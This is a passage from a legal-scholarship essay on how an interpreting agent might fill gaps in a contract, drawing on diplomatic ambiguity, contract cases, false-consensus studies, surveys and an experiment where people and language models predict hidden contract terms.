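If the parties never thought about touring, this is hard to deny as a claim about their actual intentions. It is less clear whether there is a fact about what they *would* have intended. Suppose the same two parties had made six earlier loans, and each time had discussed touring and allowed it for a fee. It would be reasonable to say they would have done so again, and evidence of this kind can be strong or weak. In Arbel and Hoffman's own experiments, people and language models guess terms hidden from real contracts, which tests how much of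 this evidence a document contains.

For a single loan with no such history, what the parties would have agreed might have depended on who raised the subject first, or on whether another museum had telephoned that morning. There may then be no definite answer even about the hypothetical bargain. Lipshaw argues in *The Bewitchment of Intelligence* that what parties negotiate tightly bears only a random relationship to what they later dispute. If so, ten careful paragraphs on humidity are poor evidence that the parties had a plan for touring.

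*Contract Lore as Heuristic Starting Points*, a reply to Hillman, argues that the importance of the parties' intent is "more truth than myth". That may well be right about contracts as a whole, since parties intend most of the terms they write down, but it doesn't show that they had an intention about a point they overlooked.

Dworkin raised a different objection, that hypothetical agreements don't bind people at all. Suppose that on Monday I don't know what my painting is worth and would have sold it to you for $100. On Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. You can't demand on Wednesday that I sell it for $100 just because I would have agreed to that on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is no contract. So even if the agent could prove that the museum would have accepted a tour, this wouldn't show that the museum had accepted one. Charny takes the objection seriously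 and looks instead to the parties' autonomy, a fair allocation of benefits and lower costs of making contracts to justify using hypothetical agreements.

A constructivist can agree with all of this and give up the claim about intent. According to Arbel and Hoffman, Hillman recommends that reformers stop presenting the parties' intent as the goal of gap filling and discuss social goals more frankly. Stevens (2014), in a lecture on interpretation, argued more broadly that lawyers should stop saying they are searching for the intentions of the people who made a contract, will or statute. The agent could tell the collector and the museum that they never decided whether the painting could tour, that it has allowed a summer tour because this burdens the schools least, and that they are free to agree on something else. This deceives nobody, and it shows the museum which part of the decision comes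 from the contract and which from the agent. The museum can then dispute the agent's reasons without denying that it ever held the purpose in question.

But candour doesn't give the agent the right to decide. The museum may believe the explanation and still object that it never accepted the rule, which was Baron Martin's complaint in the Peerless case. A court can answer that the state has given it authority over such disputes, but the agent has only the authority the two parties gave it.

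An interpreter's acknowledgement that it constructed the purpose can also get lost. Cooke's judgment made it fairly plain that the court was not just translating the two texts, but the phrase "the principles of the Treaty" makes it easy to suppose that the signatories adopted the principles in 1840. Te Ao Māori News' *Labour labels Treaty review ‘disgusting’ as Government moves to standardise clauses* (2026) quotes Goldsmith as saying the review found about 28 laws that refer to the principles. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale if the agent wrote "touring in summer is within the spirit of the loan" in its file. A new director who read the note in the fourth year could not tell that the parties had never agreed to it unless the agent had also recorded that it made the rule itself.

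## The view that the parties left the question open

Suppose again that the collector and the museum struck out their rival phrases, "in several cities" and "in the museum", before signing. If the agent constructs a purpose that decides whether the painting may tour, it answers a question the parties considered and decided not to answer, even if it admits that it constructed the purpose.

On the fifth view, the agent should treat the parties' decision to leave the question of touring open as part of the agreement. They agreed that the museum would borrow and show the painting, but put off the question of touring because neither would give way. An agent who answers that question by giving the agreement a single purpose misstates what they did. The agent may also take away what made it possible for them to sign, since each accepted the clause only because it left its own position intact.

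On this view, the parties did share an intention about touring, which was that neither would have to concede the point yet. An agent can honour that intention, but it doesn't settle the collector's request.

### Agreement without agreed reasons

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, gave the best-known account of such arrangements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argues that people who disagree about fundamental questions can often live under common rules without settling those questions first. For example, some supporters of an endangered species law think humans have duties to nature, while others care about the medicines that rare plants might yield. They can all back it without deciding who is right.

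People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. The drafters of a constitution may all want to protect free speech, though some think this covers commercial advertising and others don't. They can use general words to finish the constitution and leave the question of advertising to somebody else.

In the loan, the collector and the museum want the painting on the wall for different reasons, but this leaves no question open, because both know where it should hang on Monday. They do leave a question open by accepting the words "public display" while disagreeing about whether they cover other cities. So the agent can't infer from the parties' different aims that they meant to postpone a decision.

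Sunstein thinks silence about fundamentals saves time, lets people respect one another's deepest convictions, and leaves room for them to change their minds. He accepts that people can agree on something unjust, and that they may need a fuller theory to see the injustice. He is mainly concerned with judges and citizens, who have to live together whether or not they agree. But the collector could have lent the painting to somebody else, so the case for leaving a contract's purpose open has to rest more on what these two parties chose.

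### Two diplomatic texts

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording they leave unclear on purpose to make agreement possible. Security Council Resolution 242 is the standard example. In the war of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. That November, the Council unanimously called for the "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", an end to belligerency, and respect for every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries".

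The Arab states took this to mean all the territories. They could cite the preamble, which declares it inadmissible to acquire territory by war, and the French version, *des territoires*, which most naturally means "from the territories". Israel replied that the English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", and that the parties still had to negotiate the secure boundaries to which it would withdraw.

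Council members knew about this difference when they voted. The Soviet Union had submitted a draft that required both sides to return to the positions they held before 5 June, but did not press it to a vote. India's delegate announced that he understood the British text to require total withdrawal. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who had introduced that text, answered that each delegation spoke only for itself and that only the resolution would bind them.

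Israel, Egypt and Jordan could all accept the wording of Resolution 242. Egypt and Israel based their 1979 peace treaty on it, and Israel then withdrew from all of the Sinai, roughly nine-tenths of the land it had captured. But the resolution left the other borders to be settled later, and governments still quote it against each other. Some of the British and American diplomats who worked on the text later said that they had left out "the" before "territories" so that the old lines could change. If they were right, the resolution settled that Israel need not return to exactly those lines and left open only how far the new ones could differ.

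China and the United States were more open about their disagreement in the Shanghai Communiqué, which they issued in February 1972 at the end of President Nixon's visit. Each set out its views in separate paragraphs. China declared that Taiwan was one of its provinces. The United States, which still recognised the rival government in Taipei, wrote that it "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait "maintain there is but one China" and that Taiwan is part of it. It added that it "does not challenge that position".

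American officials have taken "acknowledges" to mean that they took note of a claim without endorsing it. Beijing has treated the sentence as a commitment to its own principle that Taiwan is part of one China. The difference between these readings grew when the two governments established diplomatic relations in 1979. The Chinese text of that year's communiqué used *chengren* for "acknowledges", which can also mean "recognises", and American officials told the Senate that they considered the English text binding. The ambiguity let the two governments deal with each other for seven years before the United States broke off relations with Taipei. It also postponed the question of Taiwan's status, and nobody in the negotiations represented most of the people who lived there.

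In the communiqué, the governments wrote down two positions on Taiwan and agreed to go ahead anyway. A reader who treated either one as their shared purpose would misread the document.

### The envelope maker's gamble

An American court had to decide what happens when private parties sign an agreement with unclear wording. Colfax, an envelope maker, had seventeen printers represented by a union. The company was too small to bother joining the union's negotiations with other Chicago printing firms, so the union sent it a summary of the changes those firms had agreed to. The 1991 summary contained the entry '4C 60" Press--3 Men'.

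Under the old agreement, a four-colour press that printed sheets 45 to 50 inches wide needed three workers, and a wider one needed four. Colfax's presses printed 78-inch sheets. Its president, Charles Patten, thought the new entry covered presses of 60 inches and over, which would have let him use one fewer worker on each press. The union meant presses of up to 60 inches, so nothing would change for Colfax. Patten signed the summary, but when the union later sent him a corrected copy of the full agreement that spelled out its own reading, he refused to sign it. Colfax then asked the court to declare that it had no contract with the union.

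Posner (1994), in *Colfax Envelope Corp. v. Local No. 458-3M*, ruled that Colfax had to take the dispute to an arbitrator, as its agreements with the union had long provided. He wrote that people often agree to a term that each understands differently, because they would rather gamble on a favourable interpretation later than resolve every possible disagreement now. Colfax had taken that gamble, and it couldn't get out of the contract if it lost.

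He contrasted this with misunderstandings that neither side could see, as in the case of the two ships called Peerless. In a later example, a seller quoted a price of "fifty-six twenty", meaning $5,620, and the buyer took it to mean $56.20. Both had been careless, but neither suspected a second meaning, so neither had gambled, and the court let them abandon the deal. But it was obvious that an entry about a 60-inch press might not apply to a 78-inch one.

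Posner's test is whether Colfax *should have realised* that the term was unclear. Patten may never have thought he was taking a risk, because union members had told him that Colfax would really like the changes. The ruling therefore treats a careless reader like one who has deliberately left a question open. That may be a fair way to allocate the risk, but it isn't evidence that Colfax chose to leave the number of workers undecided. The trial judge, however, thought the term was unambiguous, and Judge Cudahy, who sat with Posner, was inclined to agree with her. The summary had no entry for a four-colour 78-inch press, so Cudahy inferred that the old rule for such presses still applied.

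The collector and the museum fit Posner's description better than Colfax does, because they struck out the two phrases themselves and knew what they were leaving unclear. On his reasoning, neither could now cancel the loan on the ground that they had never agreed about touring, and both would have to accept a court's or arbitrator's reading of the agreement.

### Enforcing only what they settled

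However, people who leave a point open may not want an outsider to settle it. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, discusses parties who mark a term "to be agreed upon" because they could not agree on it. He distinguishes this from using an arbitrator, which suits people who will accept a compromise but can't agree on what is fair. The parties he discusses want to keep a veto over any compromise and want the points they have settled to stay settled.

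When the parties leave a term open, a court may either fill the gap with a reasonable term, in which case both sides lose the veto, or hold that the agreement is too indefinite to enforce, in which case either side can abandon the whole agreement. Ben-Shahar proposes that each party should be able to enforce the agreement, but only on the terms most favourable, within reason, to the other.

He illustrates this with a landlord and a tenant who agree on everything about a lease except the rent. Reasonable rents for such a property run from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. The second row shows the figures under the rule that unclear terms are read against the drafter, if the landlord drafted the lease.

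| How the court fills the gap | Rent if the tenant sues | Rent if the landlord sues |
|---|---|---|
| With a typical term | About $4,000 | About $4,000 |
| Against the drafter, here the landlord | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Ben-Shahar's rule | $5,000 | $3,000 |

The tenant can't complain that she never agreed to pay $3,000, because it is the best rent she could reasonably have hoped for. Ben-Shahar admits that her consent is still a fiction, but thinks it is less fictional than the claim that two deadlocked parties would both have accepted $4,000. Some courts have already reasoned this way. In a California case, a buyer agreed to pay $50,000 for 16 acres of a 450-acre property, and the parties left the location for later. When the seller backed out, the court enforced the sale but let the seller choose the parcel.

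The rule is also meant to encourage people to invest in an unfinished deal. If the museum has built a special case for the painting, the collector can't force the museum to give up settled terms by threatening to take the painting back. Ben-Shahar limits the rule to gaps that the parties left on purpose, in agreements where they had settled enough to show that they meant to be bound. He concedes that a court may struggle to identify a party's most favourable terms, for example when its earlier proposals are out of date.

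Suppose the collector demands the painting back in the second year. Under Ben-Shahar's rule, the museum could hold the collector to the loan only if it accepted a reasonable tour. If the museum wanted to get out instead, the collector could hold it to the loan only by agreeing that the painting would stay at the museum.

But neither of them wants to abandon the loan, and Ben-Shahar notes that his rule constrains only a party that would rather abandon the deal. If the agent applied the rule to the tour anyway, the result would depend on who had to sue, because whoever sued to enforce the loan would be held to the other side's terms. If the collector sued for permission to tour, the museum's terms would apply and the painting would stay. If the collector was already taking the painting and the museum sued to stop it, the collector's terms would apply and the painting would go on tour.

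### A clause that had lost its meaning

Unclear wording can also survive for decades without anyone having chosen to leave a question open. Governments that issue bonds commonly promise that the bonds will rank *pari passu* (roughly, "with equal step") with their other debts. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, describe this as a standard provision "that almost no one seems to understand". Lawyers had copied it from one contract to the next until it lost much of its meaning, and had added jargon that made it even harder to interpret. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010), in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, found that the stories lawyers told about the clause didn't explain where it came from or what it meant.

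The clause became important when Argentina restructured its debt and some creditors, known as holdouts, refused to take part. Some versions of the clause say only that the bonds rank equally, but Argentina's said they rank equally "in right of payment". One holdout, a fund called NML Capital, argued that Argentina therefore couldn't pay the creditors who had accepted the restructuring without also paying the holdouts. Federal courts in New York agreed, and gave weight to the extra words. Their injunction also barred others from helping Argentina pay only the creditors who had accepted. According to Credit Slips' *The Pari Passu Strategy in Venezuela* (2018), this led to another massive default, because the government refused to pay the holdouts and found no way round the injunction.

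The courts assumed that people who write different words mean different things. *Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) tested this assumption using 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. Drafters who had chosen the variants for a reason would be expected to keep them after the ruling, or to write new ones that preserved the differences, while drafters whose variants came from careless copying would be expected to go back to a single version. Drafters didn't begin to make meaningful revisions until late 2014, after governments had issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the old wording. They then returned to a single version.

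This supports the conclusion that the differences were accidental, but not decisively. A government that had chosen the stronger wording to reassure lenders would also have had good reason to drop it after seeing what happened to Argentina.

The collector and the museum struck out the two phrases because they were considering the question of touring. If they had copied "shall be kept on public display" from an old form that neither had thought about, the clause could look just like one left vague on purpose, but the case for respecting their silence would be much weaker. An agent that supplied an answer would not be overriding a decision to postpone one.

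### Telling a choice from an oversight

The signed contract looks the same whether a term has lost its meaning or the parties left it vague on purpose. *Black Hole Apparitions* (Bernstein 2017), a reply to the bond study, argues that courts would often be unable to tell which happened. Sensible parties may leave a term vague because they will know more when the problem arises, or because it probably never will. Each may also expect to be in the stronger bargaining position later. Even someone who notices a meaningless clause may leave it alone, since asking to change the usual wording can make the other side suspect them of being quick to sue.

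The parties may also have considered an obvious possibility that their contract does not mention. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue in *More Is Less* that a term for one contingency can become a reference point when the parties bargain about others. If the contract allowed a tour whenever the museum closed for repairs, the collector might cite that tour as the fair standard in an ordinary year, while the museum might cite the clause to show that tours were for emergencies. The parties could do better to leave repairs out of the contract, even though both could see that the roof was old.

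The agent therefore has to look beyond the contract, and drafts are probably the best place to start. If two rival phrases disappear from the same draft, that suggests a deadlock. If only "in several cities" disappears, the collector may have conceded the point, and if only "in the museum" disappears, the museum may have thought the words unnecessary. A note reading "leave touring for next year" would be stronger evidence than any deletion, provided both sides had seen it. If only the collector knew that the clause was unclear and kept quiet about it, then the collector alone left the question open.

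Once the parties are in dispute, their own accounts will be less helpful. Bernstein points out that in the Argentine case neither side claimed that the clause was meaningless. Each argued for a meaning that suited it, and she explains why this is sensible. Suppose the collector and the museum each prefer their own reading to whatever a court would impose if it found that the clause had no meaning. If the museum admits that the clause is meaningless, it gives up its chance of winning outright, whatever the collector argues. The same is true of the collector, so both insist on a meaning even if neither believes there is one. The same incentive would lead them to tell the agent that the clause was always clear, although they had left it open on purpose.

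This sorting also matters when predicting missing terms from the rest of a contract. Arbel and Hoffman are optimistic about such predictions but limit their claim to cases in which the parties "did not deliberately disagree". A prediction might correctly identify the term most lenders and museums write into their contracts, and still give the collector and the museum a term that one of them had refused to sign.

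### Who gains while the question stays open

An agent with good evidence that the parties left the point open on purpose could leave it open too. This works best when nobody needs an answer yet. The painting hung in the museum for a year and both sides were content. Announcing the true meaning of "public display" during that time could only have started a quarrel.

Once the collector asks for a tour, waiting hurts one party more than the other. While governments argued about Resolution 242, Israel held the captured land and built settlements on some of it. Over Taiwan, each government could believe that waiting would help it, and Mao told Henry Kissinger in 1973 that China could wait a hundred years. The collector can't wait like that, because the loan lasts only five years. If the agent leaves the matter open until the loan ends, the museum will have had everything it asked for and the collector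 won't have got the tour. They may both have accepted that outcome in the first year, but the agent can't assume they did.

The agent could instead send the point to someone the parties have authorised to decide it, as Posner did with the dispute at Colfax. This respects their agreement if they named an arbitrator or choose one now. If each meant to keep a veto, they would have to give it up before anyone but a court could impose an answer.

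The agent could instead reopen talks, which is closest to what people usually mean when they write "to be agreed". Whether talks are likely to succeed depends on why the parties disagreed. Ben-Shahar draws here on the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same probabilities can't keep different estimates once those estimates are common knowledge between them. If the museum resisted touring because it feared damage to the canvas, a conservator's report that both sides trusted might lead them to agree. If it just wants the painting at home while the schools are open, no report will change that, and the collector will have to offer something in return.

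The talks should cover only the tour. Ben-Shahar describes a norm among treaty negotiators that settled articles stay settled while they argue about the rest. If the collector could use the request for a tour to renegotiate the length of the loan, the museum would lose the security it gained by signing an incomplete agreement, and next time it might refuse to sign until they had agreed on everything.

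## How often parties agree on less than they think

If the collector and the museum almost always meant the same thing by their words, the agent could usually find their common intention and would need the other four views only for rare accidents like the two ships called Peerless. But if parties often attach different meanings to the same clause without noticing, the search for a common intention will often fail, and nobody will have had a reason to raise the matter before signing. Researchers have some evidence about which of these is closer to the truth.

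### Contaminated sand and a dynamite blast

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, wrote two stories based on insurance disputes that had divided American courts. In one, employees who tested sandblasting equipment inhaled contaminated sand and developed a serious lung disease. Their employer's insurance had a special provision for injuries caused by "pollution". In the other, a ski lodge used dynamite to level ground, and the blast damaged a house a quarter of a mile away. The insurance provision in this story concerned "earth movement", including "earth sinking, rising, or shifting".

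Each participant read one story and answered whether pollution, or earth movement, had caused the damage. They then guessed how many out of 100 people would give the same answer. The researchers asked 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a busy park, and then 64 state and federal judges at a conference. The table leaves out those who couldn't decide, and shows the judges' guesses about other judges.

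| Who answered | Answer | Share who gave it | Share they expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
| | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The laypeople split almost evenly, but each camp thought it was in a clear majority. On average, they overestimated agreement with their own answer by 19 percentage points in the pollution story and 23 in the other. Most were moderately or very confident. Sympathy for one side doesn't seem to explain the split. For half the participants, calling the sand "pollution" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer didn't. Fourteen of thirty answered yes in the first group and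 thirteen of thirty in the second.

The judges agreed with one another more, but they too overestimated how many of their colleagues shared their answers, by an average of 26 points for pollution and 15 for earth movement. They also overestimated how many laypeople would agree with them. Only four judges said the sand was pollution, and on average those four expected about 70 of 100 colleagues to say the same.

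Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own views false consensus bias. Learning about the bias may not help much. Solan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students kept overestimating agreement on answers to a personality test after the researchers had explained the bias to them.

In the Peerless case, anyone who learned there were two ships could see how the misunderstanding had happened. Solan and colleagues think words like "pollution" are more dangerous, because someone who is sure that sand isn't a pollutant may not accept that another reading is possible, even after hearing it. The collector and the museum could be in this position if each thinks its reading of "public display" is the only natural one, because then neither will think to ask the other about it.

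### Ordinary cases and odd ones

People agree about typical examples of a word and start to disagree as the examples get stranger. Solan and colleagues describe a study by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who asked 67 people whether characters in short stories had lied. In one story, Moe eats a cake and denies it. Everyone thought he had lied. In another, Superfan has tickets to a big game and phones his boss to say he is ill, then discovers that he really has food poisoning. He meant to deceive but told the truth, and 57% thought he had lied while 31% thought he hadn't.

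Contracts mostly deal with typical cases, because those are the ones people have in mind when they write a contract. A mudslide, for example, is clearly earth movement, and no court is needed to decide that. In a pilot study by Solan and colleagues, 92% of the answers to two clear-cut pollution stories were the expected ones. Their main results therefore show how readers divide over hard cases but don't estimate how common those cases are.

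The original experiment tested only two terms. *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated it on a larger scale. The researchers recruited 1,380 people online and wrote 46 groups of three stories, covering 25 terms common in consumer insurance. In one group, Tom's policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the first story, a gale damages his roof. In the second, his phone startles him during a gale and he drops a toolbox on the roof. In the third, which the researchers expected to be controversial, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house.

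On the controversial stories, participants overestimated agreement with their own answers by about 15 points on average. The error varied widely between stories, and where nearly everyone agreed, people sometimes slightly underestimated the consensus. This makes sense if people hardly adjust their guesses to the question. The researchers estimated that when actual agreement rose by ten points, guesses rose by only about two. Someone who always guesses that two-thirds of people agree with them will be roughly right in an ordinary majority and badly wrong in a small minority, like the four judges.

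The researchers misjudged some of the stories themselves. They expected most people to reject the claims written to fall outside the policies, but participants did so in only 72% of their answers, compared with the 89% in which they accepted the claims written to fall inside. In a few groups of stories, such as one about identity theft, answers to the supposedly clear stories looked much like answers to the controversial one. The researchers suggest that they may have had a false consensus bias of their own, though participants may also have wanted the policyholder to win. They also tested a language model, now an old one, which was poor at predicting where people would agree.

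*Traditional and Computational Canons* offers more encouraging evidence. It examines conflicts between pairs of canons, the rules of thumb lawyers use to interpret legal texts. About three-quarters of participants tended to choose the same reading. Lawyers paid for accuracy predicted the majority's reading at a similar rate, so people with a reason to think about other readers can predict their interpretations fairly well.

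The two parties to a contract may read it differently even when most readers agree on its meaning. If a share *p* of readers favours one reading and everyone else favours the other, two readers picked at random will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 37.5% when three-quarters of readers favour the same reading, and 18% when nine in ten do.

### Different ideas of a finch

The problem may not be limited to unusual cases. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half the participants compared animals, and the other half compared American politicians. Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't just guessing. But two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

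The researchers then grouped people who gave similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only if the better fit justifies the extra complexity. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty different meanings in the population. Participants also guessed how many others would agree with each answer. Their average guess stayed near two-thirds across most levels of actual agreement, including for answers that almost nobody else gave.

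Contracts about finches can still work, because two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin than a whale and still always agree about which birds are finches. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing a concept. The collector may associate "display" with crowds and the museum may associate it with school groups, while both agree, for every room in which the painting might hang, on whether hanging it there counts as display. The study's more useful result for contracts is that people's guesses about how much agreement there is are a poor guide to the real amount.

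### Pairs who work together

All these participants were strangers to one another. Organisational psychologists have studied people who deal with each other. They look at the "psychological contract", which is each side's beliefs about what the two owe one another. This is close to the social contract that Lax and Sebenius want negotiators to discuss.

Dabos and Rousseau (2004), in *Mutuality and reciprocity in the psychological contracts of employees and employers*, collected reports from both members of 80 pairs in 16 university research centres. Each pair was a staff scientist and the research director who acted for the university in shaping the scientist's terms of employment. When their accounts of what they owed each other matched more closely, research tended to be more productive and the intention to stay stronger. Agreement may not have caused these results, since a project that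 is going well may also make both people readier to agree.

*Exploring reciprocity through the lens of the psychological contract* reports a survey of 1,400 public sector employees and 84 managers. The two groups broadly agreed on the norm of reciprocity, the idea that each side should repay what the other does. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the experiments. But people can agree on a general norm more easily than on how to apply it. An employee and a manager can both believe that extra effort deserves a reward and still disagree about whether answering emails on Sunday is extra effort.

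Insurance customers are parties to a contract whose terms they rarely discuss with anyone. Schwarcz (2026) and his co-authors tested whether consumers understood the standard American homeowners policy better after reading key excerpts from it. Reading the excerpts improved their understanding only moderately in some scenarios and made them less accurate in others. So even a careful customer may misunderstand the policy, and an insurer that has followed years of court disputes over a clause will know things about it that the customer doesn't.

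### Why bystanders may mislead us

The people in the park had no contract with anyone. They read a few sentences about a dispute that the researchers had chosen because courts disagreed about it, so unanimous answers would have been surprising. Two real parties should agree more often than two strangers, because they can ask each other questions and avoid partners who seem to want something different. If they belong to the same trade, they may also have learned to use a word in the same way.

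There are also reasons to expect parties to agree on less. Parties have interests, so the collector will find it easier than a bystander would to believe that the clause allows a tour. The parties in *Frigaliment* shared a trade but still ended up in a lawsuit over the meaning of "chicken". Talking helps only with the points people think to raise, and false consensus bias makes them less likely to raise those points.

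Misunderstandings can also seem more common than they are to someone who sees only disputes. Suppose that over five years the agent has to answer 1,000 questions about the loan, on matters such as cleaning, lighting and photographs, and that the parties' understandings differ on 20 of them. Suppose also that the parties quarrel about half of those 20 and about 1% of the other 980, perhaps because one of them regrets the deal. There are then about ten quarrels of each kind. A judge who saw only the quarrels would find a real difference in understanding in about half of them, although the parties understood the loan in the same way on 98% of the questions.

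These figures are invented, but they show how someone could accept the experiments and still rely on common intention for most of an agent's daily work. The agent should be more careful when a question is unusual or the parties are already arguing about it, because their confidence that the clause is clear is then weak evidence that they ever agreed on what it means.

### Letting a survey decide

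If judges misjudge how other people read a contract, surveys could help. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose that courts settle disputed terms with large, representative surveys of the kind of people who sign such contracts. A court might survey ordinary consumers about a phone contract and diamond dealers about a sale of diamonds. If a large enough majority supported one meaning, the court would adopt it. Otherwise, the court would treat the term as ambiguous, and the party that has to prove a particular meaning would lose.

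*How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) describes some results from a survey method tried on five real cases. In one case, a plane crashed in international waters on its way from New York to Puerto Rico. The insurance covered losses within the United States, its territories, Canada or Mexico. Of 1,000 respondents, 51% thought the policy probably or definitely did not cover the crash, and 26% thought it did. The trial court had also ruled against coverage, but the appeal court reversed that ruling.

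In another case, a child was hurt while a neighbour was being paid to look after him, and the neighbour's home insurance excluded injuries from "business pursuits", with a complicated exception. In the survey, 47% of respondents thought the policy didn't cover the injury and 34% thought it did, which may be too narrow a lead to count. When the researchers removed the exception and shortened the clause, 58% thought the injury wasn't covered and 28% thought it was. An insurer could run such a survey before selling the policy and rewrite the clause if respondents were divided, which seems to be the method's least controversial use.

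In *Consumers' Unreasonable Textual Expectations* (2025), Hoffman doubts that courts will adopt the survey method, because surveys are expensive and their results uncertain. Respondents see a snippet of the contract without its commercial setting, so their disagreements are hard to interpret. In a 2017 Jotwell review, Hoffman also pointed out that respondents have a reason to read carefully, whereas the customers whose contract they are interpreting probably never read it.

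For standard terms, a survey may still be the best evidence available. In *Interpreting Contracts Without Context*, Coyle and Weidemaier consider clauses that lawyers copy from one agreement to another, from which judges can learn little about what the parties themselves meant. They find surveys and other signs of market preferences the most promising of the kinds of evidence they discuss. According to Adams Drafting's *Should Contract Provisions Mean What Most People Think They Mean?*, Coyle also drew on 86 interviews and email exchanges with lawyers about how they wanted courts to read clauses that choose which law governs a contract. These lawyers are much closer to real contracts than members of the public are, but Coyle was not comparing the two sides of a single deal.

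Surveys are a difficult way to find a common intention, because a survey can produce a clear winner that most pairs of respondents would not share. In the plane case, 51% of respondents supported the winning reading. If we picked two respondents at random to be the insurer and the customer, the chance that both held that reading would be 0.51², or about 26%.

A survey is a method of objective interpretation, so it can also miss an unusual meaning that two parties shared. In the Restatement's bridge example, the builder and the customer both counted only the top of the deck as its concrete surface. Most builders in a survey might include the sides, but this wouldn't change what those two had agreed. Likewise, if 80% of collectors and museum directors thought that "public display" allowed a tour, the agent would learn how a reasonable person might read the clause, but not what this collector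 told this museum over lunch.

### Asking both sides on signing day

A better study would question both parties to a new contract separately, on the day they signed it. It would ask each of them, for example, whether the clause allows a six-month tour, a weekend in a neighbouring town, or a month in a conservator's studio. Each would also predict the other's answer, and could reply that they had never thought about the case.

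| What the parties answer | What they expect of each other | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Agreement | A common understanding |
| Different things | Agreement | A misunderstanding that neither has noticed |
| Different things | Disagreement | A difference both know about, perhaps one they left open on purpose |
| Neither had considered it | No view | An oversight |

If the collector expected the museum to disagree but the museum didn't expect the collector to, only the collector would know about the misunderstanding, and the museum's meaning would prevail under the Restatement's rule.

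The researchers would need to choose contracts before any dispute arose, and to include ordinary and odd test cases in proportion to how often they occur. Otherwise they could produce almost any rate of disagreement by choosing odder cases. They could also compare each collector's answers with those of a museum that had signed a similar loan agreement with someone else. If actual partners agreed no more often than these mismatched pairs, choosing and talking to each other would have done little to give them a common understanding, and the experiments with strangers would be a better guide than they now seem.

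Timing matters because people's views of what is clear change with what they want. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers when they were asked whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous. Asking whether ordinary readers would disagree about its meaning did not produce the same bias. On signing day, the collector may not yet want a tour, and so has less reason to read the clause as covering one.

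The study's questions could clear up the misunderstandings it was trying to count, because a collector who has just been asked about touring may well raise it with the museum. The researchers could ask both sides to keep their answers private until the loan ended. But they would then sometimes watch two people sign a contract while knowing that the two understood it differently, which would be hard to justify when the contract covers something as valuable as a painting.

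## Whether language models can recover what the parties would have written

Questioning both sides on signing day might change their agreement, and that is no longer possible for a contract signed years ago. In an experiment from August 2026, Arbel and Hoffman tested predictions about agreements without questioning the parties. They took real contracts, hid one negotiated term, and asked people and language models to predict its effect from the rest of the document. They could mark the answers because they knew the hidden term.

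They borrowed the method from machine learning, where developers train language models by hiding words in a text and having the models predict them. They wanted to test lawyers' general assumption that when a contract does not address a point, the rest of the document gives little evidence of what the parties wanted. On that assumption, a judge who fills the gap must draw on something else, such as a legal default or the judge's own idea of good policy. If the document contains much more evidence than lawyers have assumed, the agent could fill many gaps in the loan by prediction and would less often have to construct a purpose.

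### The artist's cancelled show

One of the contracts was between a talent agency and the Chicago rapper Polo G, who was about to tour Europe. It promised him a $40,000 fee plus travel expenses, and the agency earned a commission. The researchers changed the names and invented a dispute in which the artist slips, falls and has to cancel the show. The readers had to say whether the agency still gets its commission.

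Under a clause the readers couldn't see, the agency kept its commission if the performance did not take place "for whatever reason", unless its own gross negligence was the cause. The readers saw everything else and had four options. In two of them the agency got nothing, either because there was no fee to pay it from or because a medical emergency cancels all payments. In the third it got part of its commission. In the fourth, which was correct, it got the full commission because it had brokered the deal.

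An attentive reader could find clues. In the visible part of the same paragraph, the agency's work for the artist counted as done once it had brokered a deal with the promoter. Under another section, the artist had to return deposits if an accident forced him to cancel, and a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. But the visible text did not specify how much the agency would get or make an exception for gross negligence. Readers who answered correctly were then asked when the agency would lose its commission.

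The second contract was between an injured worker and a law firm. Its hidden clause gave the firm its full percentage if the client settled without telling the firm. The third was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. In the invented dispute, the tea company forecasts that it will need another 110,000 bottles, the manufacturer makes them, and the tea company refuses to take them. The hidden clause allowed the manufacturer to charge for bottles it was holding because of a forecast.

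| Readers | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 465 | 55% |
| Law students | 77 | Slightly above laypeople |
| Lawyers and judges | 48 | 59% |
| Language models | 6, each run 20 times | 88% |

The models scored between 70% (GLM 5.1) and 100% (Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 25% for guessing. The lawyers scored higher than the laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

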